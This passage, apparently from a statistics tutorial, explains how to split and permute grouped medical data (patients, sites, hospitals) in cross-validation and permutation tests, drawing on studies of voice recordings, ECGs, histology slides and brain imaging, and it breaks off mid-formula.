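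Under a record-wise split, that person is the patient being tested, so only the noise is left and the squared error is about 1. For a new patient, that person is someone else, and the difference between two people's typical scores has variance 2, which raises the error to 3 once the noise is included. Always guessing the population average would give an error of 2, so the record-wise split makes the model look twice as good as guessing when it is actually worse for new patients. In the formula, the covariance is 1 for the record-wise predictions and 0 for new patients, which gives the same answer, w = 2.

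*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extended the correction to common measures of classification error and to neural networks. An analyst can keep the ordinary folds and add an estimate of the bias. However, the method requires a good model of the correlation, and its derivation assumes that the features of different records are independent draws, which isn't true of voice recordings from one person. For diagnosis, holding out people is simpler and seems safer.

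Underfitting is also a real effect, but the score should reflect most of it. If a model fails on someone because the training set had nobody similar, it will fail on patients like that person in the clinic. Only the loss of training data is artificial, since the final model will be trained on everyone. Holding out one person in 42 removes about 2% of the people from training, whereas holding out one in four removes a quarter. When Saeb and colleagues simulated extra people, the subject-wise error was close to the error on those people. Shuffling labels by subject is another way to check the underfitting explanation.

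Little's warning about the confound itself still holds. Varoquaux agreed that changing the split can measure a confound's effect but can't remove it. He gave the example of predicting a person's age from a brain scan. Older people tend to move more in the scanner, and movement changes the images. The researchers in that study therefore also tested their model on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Training on such a subset would have been worse, because it would have thrown away data and produced a model whose predictions any unusual movement could distort.

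Little suggested running both splits and treating an unexpected gap between their scores as a sign of identity confounding. This is a good diagnostic, as long as the researcher then reports the subject-wise score as the estimate for new patients.

### When the model will follow people it knows

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* calls subject-wise testing the only valid measure of a model's usefulness to unseen subjects. That claim doesn't extend to a device that will keep monitoring patients it already has data on, because holding out all of a patient's data would test the device without information it will have in use.

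A random split of each patient's records isn't right for this either. Saeb and colleagues noted that it lets a model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones, so the model may learn about the disease from the patient's future. Varoquaux recommended holding out future measurements instead.

Yuval and Rosset's framework covers records that share one random effect for the person and another for the day. When a model is used on a known patient tomorrow, its training data will reflect that person's effect but not the new day's. A random split puts records from the same day in both the training and test sets, so it overestimates performance even for known patients whose condition is stable. The test set should consist of whole days or sessions, preferably the latest ones.

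*MedMamba* (2026), a paper on classifying medical time series, mentions another case, a device calibrated to each user. To test such a device, one could train the model on other people's recordings and a new user's first few, then score it on that user's later recordings.

Baygin and colleagues advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is in use before they choose a split:

| What will be new | Example | What to hold out |
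|---|---|---|
| More records from the same people and sessions | Filling gaps in a recording | Random records |
| Later records from known people | Monitoring a patient at home | Each person's latest sessions |
| New people at the same hospitals | Diagnosing next month's patients | Whole people |
| New hospitals | Selling the software elsewhere | Whole hospitals |

The choice of split can also depend on the number of subjects. *NeuralBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models of brain recordings, holds out whole people for most of its tasks. For a few datasets with fewer than ten subjects, it holds out everyone's last sessions or runs. That is a reasonable way to use a small dataset, but the resulting scores measure performance on people the model saw in training, so they shouldn't be compared with scores on held-out people.

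### When the choice makes little difference

Hornung and colleagues simulated clusters in which the outcome, unlike a diagnosis, varied from record to record. When the features also varied freely within each cluster, the ordinary error estimate was slightly too low with 10 clusters, and they saw no notable difference with 50. The gap was much larger when one feature was constant within each cluster, as family income is within a household.

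In *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, Karim and Hossain (2026) compared random folds with folds of whole clusters in three American health surveys, where most clusters are geographic areas. The models predicted chronic pain, diabetes and suicidal thoughts. The AUCs from the two kinds of folds never differed by more than 0.004.

To anticipate this, they fitted a preliminary model and computed the intraclass correlation of its predictions within clusters. The correlation was between 0.02 and 0.04 in the surveys. In their simulations, random folds overstated the AUC by 0.003 when the correlation was 0.21, by 0.011 at 0.39 and by 0.024 at 0.62. They suggest always using whole-cluster folds when it is about 0.1 or higher. The design effect, which concerns the error bars and not this bias, was a poor guide. It was 18.4 in the suicide survey, where the choice of folds made no practical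 difference.

These results don't justify record-wise splits in diagnostic studies. Neighbours in a survey are different people with different outcomes, but when each patient contributes many recordings with one diagnosis, the intraclass correlation of the outcome is 1.

### Biopsies, patients and hospitals

Vasquez, Kreft and colleagues (2024), in *Colon Tumor Discrimination Combining Independent Endoscopic Probe-Based Raman Spectroscopy*, could split their data by record, biopsy or patient. They used two optical probes to tell tumour from healthy tissue, with 303 records from one probe and 346 from the other. The records came from 61 biopsies of 27 patients.

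A record-wise split makes it easy to balance tumour and healthy records, but it puts records of the same biopsy in both the training and test sets. Splitting by biopsy prevents that, but it can still separate two biopsies from one patient, so identity confounding is still possible. Vasquez and colleagues therefore held out one patient at a time, and combining the two probes gave an AUC of 0.93. They didn't score the other two splits, so we can't tell from this study how much those would have inflated the result.

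The right split didn't protect them from other leaks. Before cross-validation, they chose which parts of the spectrum to use by testing for differences between tumour and healthy records in the whole dataset, so the test patients' labels influenced the choice of features. They also combined the repeated measurements of a biopsy as if each were an independent diagnostic test, which tends to make the final probabilities too extreme.

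Vasquez and colleagues recommend splitting at the highest level of the hierarchy. In their data that was the patient, because all the samples came from one hospital. If the probes are meant for other hospitals, the relevant split is by hospital, which their dataset doesn't allow.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compared splitting recordings at random with splitting them by source. The study combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources, some of which pool several hospitals. Each source in turn served as the final test set, while the other four supplied the data for training and cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation divided the four sources' recordings at random into four folds, while *leave-source-out* cross-validation made each source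 a fold.

The table gives the error of each estimate, calculated as the cross-validated AUC minus the AUC on the fifth source, averaged over the five rounds and the diagnoses. Brackets show the standard deviation across rounds. ResNet and the transformer are neural networks.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
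| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four models. Shared patients probably explain little of this. Four of the five sources had no patient identifiers, but in the fifth, over 96% of patients had only one recording. A network correctly identified the source of 96.9% of recordings, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Recognising the source helps with the diagnosis, since about 95% of the recordings labelled with atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder, came from a single source.

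The leave-source-out averages are close to zero, but they come from only five rounds. For ResNet, a standard deviation of 0.137 implies a standard error of about 0.06, even if we treat the rounds as independent. Any single estimate could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Leinonen and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation remains suitable when several hospitals develop a model for their own use.

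In digital pathology, some targets depend on the hospital much more than others. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, taken from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Hospitals differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue. A network could predict which hospital a slide came from, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer, and standardising the colours still left the AUC above 0.85.

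Howard and colleagues then predicted 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, first with ordinary folds and then with each hospital confined to one fold. The AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable, 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance. Tumour grade and hormone receptor status, which have a clear basis in the tissue, hardly changed.

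The ancestry result is plausibly due to models learning the hospital's staining. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides where most patients had African ancestry. As we would expect, models trained with ordinary folds more often mistook its European-ancestry patients for African-ancestry ones. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry, so this check is suggestive at best.

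### What it costs to hold out large groups

A dataset with thousands of patients may come from only four or five hospitals. Each hospital then strongly influences the score, as the spread in the electrocardiogram study showed. The folds also share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) explains that no general unbiased estimate exists for the variance of their average.

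Large groups can also make it impossible to balance the classes. Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to assign hospitals to three folds with similar proportions of each class. The method balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 characteristics. For one genetic marker in bowel cancer, a single hospital supplied most of the known cases, and one fold ended up with over three-quarters of the patients. One of the electrocardiogram sources had no cases of right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system, so nobody could test a model for that diagnosis there.

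Holding out a single person can cause a similar problem. If all of that person's records have the same label, the AUC for that fold is undefined, because it requires both positive and negative records. Researchers often pool the predictions from all the folds and compute one AUC, but the predictions from different folds come from models trained on slightly different mixes of classes.

Leaving out one subject at a time can bias the AUC downward. Suppose a dataset has ten patients and ten healthy people, and a useless model always predicts the proportion of patients in its training set. It predicts 9/19, or 0.47, when we hold out a patient, and 10/19, or 0.53, when we hold out a healthy person. Every patient gets a lower score than every healthy person, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) found a milder form of this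 bias in random forests and nearest-neighbour models. Larger test folds with the same class proportions avoid most of it. Varoquaux also advised against leaving out one unit at a time and recommended test sets of 10 to 20% of the data.

Holding out a hospital also leaves less variety to learn from. In the electrocardiogram study, the cross-validated models learned from three sources and the final model from four, which may be why the transformer's leave-source-out estimate was 0.03 too low. With only two or three hospitals, the loss could be much greater, and more folds can't reduce it because there are no more hospitals. In medicine, Leinonen and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy a model, but an estimate based on two hospitals could also lead a team to abandon a good model.

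When the ideal folds aren't feasible, Karim and Hossain suggest first trying to balance the folds across the survey's regions or other strata, using as many folds as the data allow. If that fails, they suggest giving up the balance but keeping each cluster whole. If that is also impossible, they recommend reporting that the estimate can't be obtained from the data, instead of quietly going back to random folds.

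## How are permutations designed to respect nested data?

Testing a model on people it has not seen gives a fairer score, but with a dozen people even a useless model can score well by luck. A permutation test shows how often that would happen. The test works only if each shuffled dataset could have occurred if the labels were unrelated to the data, and most shuffles of grouped data fail this condition. For example, if an analyst shuffles diagnoses across individual recordings, nearly every shuffled dataset will contain people labeled as having the disease in some of their recordings and not in others.

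In a hypothetical study, three sites each recruit two cases, who have the disease, and two controls, who don't. Each of the 12 subjects contributes five records. An analyst could shuffle labels among all 60 records, among the 12 subjects, or among the four subjects at each site.

### Which rearrangements are allowed

Exchangeability, the condition for a valid permutation test, only has to hold for the rearrangements that the analyst allows. If X is the dataset, this means that under the null hypothesis

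g(X) has the same distribution as X, for every allowed rearrangement g

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Records may be correlated, provided every pair is correlated to the same degree. The 12-subject study doesn't meet this condition, because two records from one subject are more alike than two from different subjects. Exchanging one record of subject 1 with one of subject 2 breaks up two sets of similar records, while exchanging all five of subject 1's records with all five of subject 2's keeps both sets intact.

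The allowed rearrangements should also form a *group* in the algebraic sense, which is unrelated to groups of records. The set must include the rearrangement that leaves everything in place and, for each rearrangement, the one that undoes it. Doing any two in a row must also give a rearrangement in the set.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) shows why it matters that the allowed rearrangements form a group in the mathematical sense. If they do, applying them all to the real dataset produces the same collection of datasets as applying them to any other member of that collection. The real dataset therefore can't be identified from the collection alone, and under the null hypothesis each member is equally likely to be the real one. The chance that the real dataset's score lands in the top 5% is then at most 5%.

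Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a small example of what can go wrong when the allowed permutations don't form a mathematical group. Four numbers, X₁ to X₄, are independent draws from one normal distribution, so the null hypothesis is true. The score is X₁ + X₂. The analyst allows three arrangements: the original order, swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both swaps give a score of X₃ + X₄. Half the time this is lower than X₁ + X₂, so only one of the three arrangements reaches the original score and p = 1/3. Under the null hypothesis, a valid test gives a p-value of 1/3 or less at most a third of the time, but this one does so half the time.

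The set lacks the arrangement produced by doing both swaps in a row. This arrangement exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and leaves the score at X₁ + X₂. Adding it makes the set a group. The p-value of 1/3 becomes 2/4, which occurs half the time, as it should.

Researchers have made this mistake with real data by using *balanced permutations*. These turn exactly half of the cases into controls and half of the controls into cases, so that any real difference between cases and controls cancels out in the shuffled data. Balanced permutations don't form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, warn that they tend to produce far too many false positives. The discarded relabellings include those most similar to the real labelling, which are also the most likely to score as high as it does.

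The permutations allowed by a rule such as "these subjects may change places freely" always form a mathematical group. The set may no longer be a group if an analyst drops permutations after comparing them with the real labelling, for instance because they change too few labels. Ramdas and colleagues describe a correction that makes any fixed set usable by combining every permutation with the inverse of one drawn at random from the set. Shuffling subjects, or subjects within sites, doesn't need this correction.

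### Why the real labelling counts

When there are too many relabellings to try, the analyst draws m of them at random and counts how many score at least as high as the real labelling. If that number is b, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1s count the real labelling, which is itself one of the allowed arrangements. Hemerik and Goeman prove that this p-value is valid when the draws come uniformly from a mathematical group.

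Leaving out the ones gives b/m, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m when ties are negligible. So b/m is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). With 1,000 draws, this hardly matters in a single test, but in a study of 30,000 genes, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

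### Blocks within blocks

Winkler and colleagues call a set of records that belong together an *exchangeability block*. Their 2014 paper describes two ways to shuffle blocks.

*Whole-block* shuffling moves all of a block's records together, in the same order. It suits a diagnosis, which is the same for all of a person's records. The general form requires blocks of the same size, because one block's records take the places of another's. For a diagnosis, it is simpler to shuffle the 12 labels among the 12 people and copy each person's new label to all of their records. This also works when people have different numbers of records, as long as the number is unrelated to the diagnosis. If clinics record patients more often than healthy people, the test can pick up that difference instead of anything in the records.

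*Within-block* shuffling exchanges records only inside their own block, and the blocks can differ in size. It suits a label that varies within a person, such as "standing" or "walking". It can't test a diagnosis, because all five of a person's records have the same label, so every shuffle reproduces the real labelling and p is always 1.

*Discriminative calibration* (2023) gives an example where shuffling within blocks is the right choice. The paper uses a classifier to check whether a Bayesian computation is accurate, and each simulation run produces a batch of related examples with different labels. Shuffling labels across all the batches produced p-values that were not uniform under the null hypothesis, so the test was invalid. Shuffling within each batch gave a valid test.

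An analyst who wants to respect the sites in the 12-subject study needs both ideas. Each subject's records move as a whole, but only within a site. This makes the sites *strata*, which are groups that labels never move between.

In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) extended the method to any number of levels by arranging the data as a tree. The dataset branches into sites, sites into subjects, and subjects into records. At each branching point, the analyst states whether the branches may be swapped. Only branches with the same structure can be swapped.

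The software that implements this is PALM, a package for permutation tests on brain images. PALM's *Exchangeability blocks*, a page of its documentation, explains how to enter the tree as a table with one row per record and one column per level. A positive number means that the units one level down may change places, and a negative number means that they stay where they are. For a miniature study with two sites, two subjects per site and two records per subject, the table would be:

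| Row | All data | Site | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, subject 1, record 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Site 1, subject 1, record 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Site 1, subject 2, record 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Site 1, subject 2, record 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Site 2, subject 1, record 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Site 2, subject 1, record 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Site 2, subject 2, record 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
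| Site 2, subject 2, record 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The −1 in the "All data" column keeps the two sites in place. The positive site numbers mean that the two subjects at each site can be swapped, and the negative subject numbers mean that each subject's records stay in order. Each site has 2! = 2 arrangements, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 arrangements in total.

Changing the "All data" column to 1 would also let the sites change places as wholes, which doubles the number to 8. To ignore the sites altogether, the analyst would delete the site column, put 1 in the "All data" column and number the subjects from −1 to −4. All four subjects could then move freely, in 4! = 24 ways. (PALM's documentation describes one example as though a negative number let the records inside a block move. That contradicts the definition in the 2015 paper, which is the one to follow.)

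### What happened with families

Winkler and colleagues tested the tree method on simulated families. One dataset had nine families, each with a pair of identical twins and two other siblings. Both the measurement and the variable used to predict it could run in families, with a strength of 0, 0.4 or 0.8. There was no true effect, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant 5% of the time.

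Free shuffling achieved that rate as long as at least one of the two variables did not run in families. When both ran in families, the rate rose to 6.4% at a strength of 0.4 and to 10.4% at 0.8, while shuffling that respected the families gave 5.0% in both cases. Diagnostic data are an extreme case of this, since all of a person's records share one label. With dozens of near-identical records per person, free shuffling can far more than double the error rate.

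Restricting the shuffles also reduces a test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. Winkler and colleagues measured the loss by comparing restricted with free shuffling on independent data, where both are valid. With the family structure of the Human Connectome Project, a brain imaging study of twins and siblings that then had 518 people, power fell only from 49.6% to 48.4%. With 18 people in five families, it fell from 48.0% to 32.5%. The researchers describe the losses as slight but consistent, which fits the large datasets but not the five-family one, where power fell by about a third.

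The loss of power depended on how thoroughly the shuffles mixed the data. In the study of 18 people, restricted shuffles moved 11 of them on average, compared with 17 for free shuffling. With 15 observations in five blocks of three, power was 34.6% when observations could move only within blocks and 38.1% when only whole blocks could move. Allowing both kinds of movement gave 46.9%, about the same as free shuffling, so both are worth allowing when both are valid.

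Winkler and colleagues also looked for links between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people from the Connectome project. Four small regions seemed significant under free shuffling, but none did when the shuffling respected the families. They conclude that the four were probably false positives. Lower power could also explain the difference, but in the simulations this family structure reduced power by only about one percentage point.

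### How many relabellings there are

With record-level shuffling of the 12-subject study, any 30 of the 60 records can be the cases. The number of ways to choose them is

60! / (30! × 30!) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷

With subject-level shuffling, any six of the 12 subjects can be the cases:

12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

With subject-level shuffling within sites, each site has 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways to choose its two cases. The choices at the three sites are independent, so there are

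6 × 6 × 6 = 216

These 216 are among the 924. The other 708 would give at least one site more cases than controls, or fewer.

The real labelling always counts towards the p-value, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of relabellings. The last column of the table allows for a tie, which is explained below.

| What the analyst shuffles | Relabellings | Smallest p-value | If swapped labels tie |
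|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Subjects | 924 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| Subjects within sites | 216 | 0.0046 | 0.0093 |

The tiny record-level minimum is no advantage, because almost all of those relabellings give some person two different diagnoses. (In practice the number of random draws would set the limit anyway.)

Taking more random draws can't lower the p-value below the limit set by the number of distinct relabellings. If an analyst makes 9,999 random draws from 216 relabellings, the real labelling will come up about 46 times by chance, so the p-value will be about 0.0047 at best. With so few relabellings, it is better to try each one once.

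### When swapped labels tie

Suppose every case becomes a control and every control becomes a case. A classifier trained on the swapped labels will usually learn the same boundary with its two sides renamed, so its predictions swap too and its accuracy stays the same. The swapped labelling therefore ties with the real one and counts towards the p-value, which doubles the smallest p-value the test can produce. Phipson and Smyth describe the same effect in two-sided tests that compare groups of equal size, where the number of distinct results halves.

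The tie isn't always exact. A classifier may default to one class when both score equally, or start from random weights, so its accuracy can change slightly when the analyst swaps the labels. The real labelling may then score slightly higher than the swapped one, giving a p-value of 1/216 instead of 2/216 for reasons unrelated to the disease. It seems safer to plan for the doubled minimum of 2/216.

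The tie doesn't occur when the classes differ in size. With five cases and seven controls, swapping the labels would give seven cases, which isn't an allowed relabelling. There are 792 ways to choose five cases from 12 subjects, so the minimum p-value is 1/792.

Software can also miss ties between permutations that produce the same labelling. UW Pressbooks' *Restricting Permutations*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, adds an invented watering treatment to a real experiment on seedlings, with two of the four blocks of land "watered". The blocks have 4! = 24 permutations but only six distinct labellings, each produced by four permutations. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 4/24, or about 0.167, so a result below 5% is impossible. The chapter arrives at p = 0.125, or 3/24, which is below that minimum.

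That figure looks wrong. Swapping the watered and unwatered halves doesn't change the test statistic, so there are only three distinct ways to split the blocks into pairs, each covering eight of the 24 permutations. The real split gives the highest value, so p should be 8/24, or 0.33. Rounding probably makes some values that should be equal differ in a distant decimal place, so they fail the "at least as high" comparison. Treating values within a tiny tolerance as equal would prevent this.

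### Resolution at different levels

Studies with several levels usually have far fewer possible relabellings at the top level than at the bottom. PRIMER-e's *Example*, from the manual of a statistics package for ecologists, uses a survey of invertebrates living on kelp in north-eastern New Zealand. It covered four locations, with two sites per location, two areas per site and five kelp holdfasts (the root-like bases of the plants) per area. R measures difference and is around 0 when units from different places are no more different than units from the same place, and 1 when every difference between places exceeds every difference within them.

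| Comparison | R | Relabellings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between locations | 0.81 | 105 | 1% |
| Between sites at a location | 0.38 | 81 | 1.2% |
| Between areas at a site | 0.26 | 126⁸ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ | far below 0.01% |

To compare locations, the test shuffles whole sites between locations. Eight sites form four pairs in 8!/((2!)⁴ × 4!) = 105 ways. Dividing by 4! again removes label swaps, since R doesn't depend on which location has which name. To compare sites, the test shuffles areas between the sites within each location. Four areas form two pairs in three ways, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements over the four locations. To compare areas, the test shuffles holdfasts between the areas within each site. Ten holdfasts split into two groups of five in 126 ways, which gives 126⁸ arrangements over the eight sites.

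The locations differ by far the most, but their p-value of 1% is the lowest possible with 105 relabellings. The sites' p-value of 1.2% is also the lowest possible, 1/81. The areas differ least but have the smallest p-value because the survey has many more holdfasts to shuffle, so ranking the three levels by p-value would put the weakest effect first.

Experimenters who assign the labels themselves can sometimes get more relabellings from the same number of subjects. Hemerik and Goeman consider a trial with eight subjects. Giving each treatment to exactly four of them allows 70 patterns, so the p-value can never fall below 1/70, or about 0.014. Tossing a coin for each subject allows 2⁸ = 256 patterns.

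They simulated this design, leaving out the two patterns in which everyone gets the same treatment. At the 1% level, it detected a large effect 70% of the time, while the four-and-four design could never detect it. At the 5% level, it detected the effect 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the four-and-four design. The experimenters must choose the design before the trial, and the test must use the assignments that the design could have produced. These assignments don't need to correspond to an algebraic group, because the random assignment itself justifies the test. A diagnostic study can't rely on this justification, because nobody assigns diseases at random.

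### The test for a classifier, step by step

For the 12-subject study, with shuffling within sites, the test goes as follows.

1. Define the full procedure in advance, including feature selection, tuning, training and cross-validation with whole subjects held out.
2. Run it on the real labels and write down the score.
3. List all 216 allowed relabellings. In a larger study, draw m of them at random.
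4. For each relabelling, reassign the diagnoses among the subjects at each site, and copy each subject's new diagnosis to all five of their records.
5. Run the full procedure again from scratch on the new labels, and write down the score.
6. Count the scores that are at least as high as the real one. If the list is complete, it already includes the real labelling, so divide the count by 216. With random draws, use (b + 1)/(m + 1).

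Retraining in step 5 is necessary to test whether the data contain anything to learn, that is, whether any classifier could do better than chance. For this purpose, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends repeating the whole procedure, including training, for each permutation. It contrasts this with a faster version that trains the classifier once and then shuffles only the test labels. The faster version tests only whether that particular classifier does better than chance.

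In small samples, the cheaper version loses a lot of resolution. If the analyst trains on two sites and tests on the third, only four subjects have labels to shuffle. That leaves six relabellings and a minimum of 1/6. (The minimum doesn't double here, because swapping the test labels of a fixed classifier turns an accuracy of 90% into 10%.)

Each permutation has to repeat the tuning as well as the training. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) did this when testing whether a language model's internal states reveal how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. Each example in the study belongs to a group of related scenarios and has one of four labels. In each of 1,000 permutations, the study randomly renamed the four labels, separately for each group, and refitted the classifier. Where the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complex models) had been chosen using the data, the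 study repeated that choice in every permutation. Examples in the same group that shared a label still share one after the renaming, but the labels no longer have a consistent meaning across groups.

The way subjects are divided into folds can also bias the test. Many analysts use the labels to give each fold a similar share of cases. If they build the folds from the real labels and reuse them after shuffling, the folds will be balanced for the real labels but not for most of the shuffled ones. Unbalanced folds can push a useless classifier's score below chance, as in the leave-one-out example with ten patients and ten healthy people. The shuffled scores would then be too low and the p-value too small. To avoid this, analysts should either ignore the labels when dividing the subjects or rebuild the folds after each shuffle. If they train with several random seeds and keep the best result,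 they must also do this for every shuffle.

Retraining can be slow. A network that takes an hour to train and test would need nine days for 216 relabellings on one machine. A smaller random sample of relabellings is still valid, but 19 draws can't give a p-value below 0.05.

### Software for restricted shuffles

An analyst with a custom classifier mainly needs a list of valid rearrangements. PALM's palm_quickperms function generates this list from the tree, and the user can export it to other programs.

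The R package permute controls permutations at three levels, as UW Pressbooks explains. Nothing moves between *blocks*, *plots* can move as wholes, and *within* controls how records move inside a plot. In the 12-subject study, the sites are blocks and the subjects are plots that move freely within their site, while the records inside each subject stay in place. The package requires balanced data. Its function for counting permutations treats swaps between subjects with the same label as separate permutations, so for this study it should return (4!)³ = 13,824 instead of 216.

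The Python package hyppo provides tests for whether two sets of variables are related. Its *Block Permutations* simulates 50 pairs of similar observations with no true effect. Free shuffling gave heavily skewed p-values, while restricted shuffling gave roughly uniform ones, whether the labels varied within pairs or between them.

Both hyppo and PALM use negative numbers to fix units in place during shuffling. In PALM the sign applies to the units one level below, while in hyppo it applies to the block that has the number, so a table written for PALM would produce the wrong shuffles in hyppo. To shuffle subjects within sites, a hyppo table would have negative site numbers, positive subject numbers and negative record numbers. With any of these packages, printing a few shuffled labellings is a useful way to check that every subject still has a single diagnosis and every site still has two cases.

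## What changes when labels are shuffled by subject instead of by record?

The test for the 12-subject study splits the data by subject and also shuffles the labels by subject, but these are separate choices. The split determines whether a model can gain from recognising people in the test set. The shuffle determines which scores count as ordinary luck. An analyst can do either one by record or by subject, which gives four combinations. The table assumes that the label is a diagnosis, or something else that stays the same for each subject. (Labels that vary within a subject need other kinds of shuffle.)

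| Split | Shuffle | Centre of the null distribution | What sets its width | What a low p-value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By record | By record | Chance | Number of test records | The model detects the disease, the subjects or both |
| By record | By subject | Above chance if the model can recognise subjects | Number of subjects and how recognisable they are | The model does better than recognising subjects would allow |
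| By subject | By record | Chance | Number of test records, which makes it too narrow | Often nothing, since a useless model can easily get one |
| By subject | By subject | Chance | Number of test subjects | The model found something that carries over to new subjects |

### Splitting and shuffling by record

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two permutation tests. The first, already widely used in computational biology, shuffles the labels across the dataset to test whether the classifier has found a real link between features and classes. The second keeps the labels in place and shuffles each feature's values among records of the same class to test whether the classifier relies on dependencies between features. Both tests shuffle by individual record.

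In grouped data, shuffling labels by record breaks both the link between features and disease and the link between subjects and labels. In the four-walker example, a classifier that copies the label of the record with the closest speed scores 100% under a record-wise split. After a record-level shuffle, each walker has a mixture of "healthy" and "Parkinson's" labels, so recognising the walker no longer helps and accuracy drops to about 50%. The p-value is therefore tiny, and it would be just as tiny if we had assigned the four diagnoses at random.

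In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), an early version of their 2019 paper, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues state the null hypothesis of this test as the classifier recognising neither the disease nor the subjects. A low p-value is evidence against this hypothesis, but it doesn't show which of the two the classifier has learned.

For the AUC, the analyst doesn't even need to shuffle. If the predictions are fixed and have no ties, shuffling the test labels by record gives AUCs with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of

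φ² = (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative test records. This is the null distribution of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to compare two sets of values. The number of subjects does not appear in it.

The formula can make a worthless score look highly significant. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used voice recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They selected 11 men with the disease and 11 without, each with at least 100 recordings, and matched them by age and, where possible, education. A random forest trained on a random half of the recordings had an AUC of 0.952 on the other half. With 550 test recordings in each class, φ is about 0.017, so the score is about 26 standard deviations above chance.

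### Giving each subject a single shuffled label

Chaibub Neto and colleagues wanted to know whether such a classifier had learned anything about the disease. Their *disease-recognition test* keeps the record-wise split but shuffles by subject:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this division throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the subjects, and copy each subject's new diagnosis to all of their records in both sets.
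3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training labels, and compute its AUC on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled AUCs that are at least as high as the real one.

The shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the disease, but each subject has the same diagnosis in the training and test sets, so a classifier can still raise its score by recognising subjects. The null distribution is therefore centred on the score that recognising subjects alone can produce. With the four walkers, there are six ways to choose two "patients". The closest-speed classifier scores 100% for all six, so p = 6/6 = 1.

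When labels were shuffled by subject for the mPower voices, the median AUC was 0.954, slightly higher than the real 0.952, and p was 0.58. The 26 standard deviations were therefore no evidence that the model had detected Parkinson's. The result held across 30 different record-wise splits, none of which gave a p-value below 0.05.

The researchers also tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Each dataset had 13 patients and 7 controls, with 10 to 20 records per subject and ten features. In one case, each person's successive records were correlated but there was no disease effect. The AUC was 0.80 with a record-wise split and 0.57 with a subject-wise split. Shuffling labels by subject gave the record-wise AUC a null distribution with a median of 0.77 and a p-value of 0.30, so the test correctly found no significant effect, even though an AUC of 0.80 could easily pass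 for a useful diagnostic model. When they added a disease effect to the same simulation, the record-wise AUC rose to 0.97 and none of 10,000 shuffles reached it.

Another simulated case matches the mixture model that Max Little proposed when he defended record-wise splits, in which each person has their own average and their records vary independently around it. The AUC was 0.89 although there was no disease effect, and p was 0.47. The null distribution also rose above chance when people had identical averages but their records varied by different amounts.

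The validity check in the preprint used 500 simulated datasets with no disease effect and no way to recognise subjects, so it didn't cover the situation the test is for, in which subjects are recognisable. This probably doesn't matter, because if diagnoses are exchangeable between subjects, every subject-level relabelling is equally likely under the null hypothesis, however recognisable the subjects are.

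### How far the null distribution moves

*Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (2018) reached the same kind of test separately. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, derived the accuracy to expect from a linear classifier when the classes don't differ at all. With K subjects in each class and an intraclass correlation of ρ, it is

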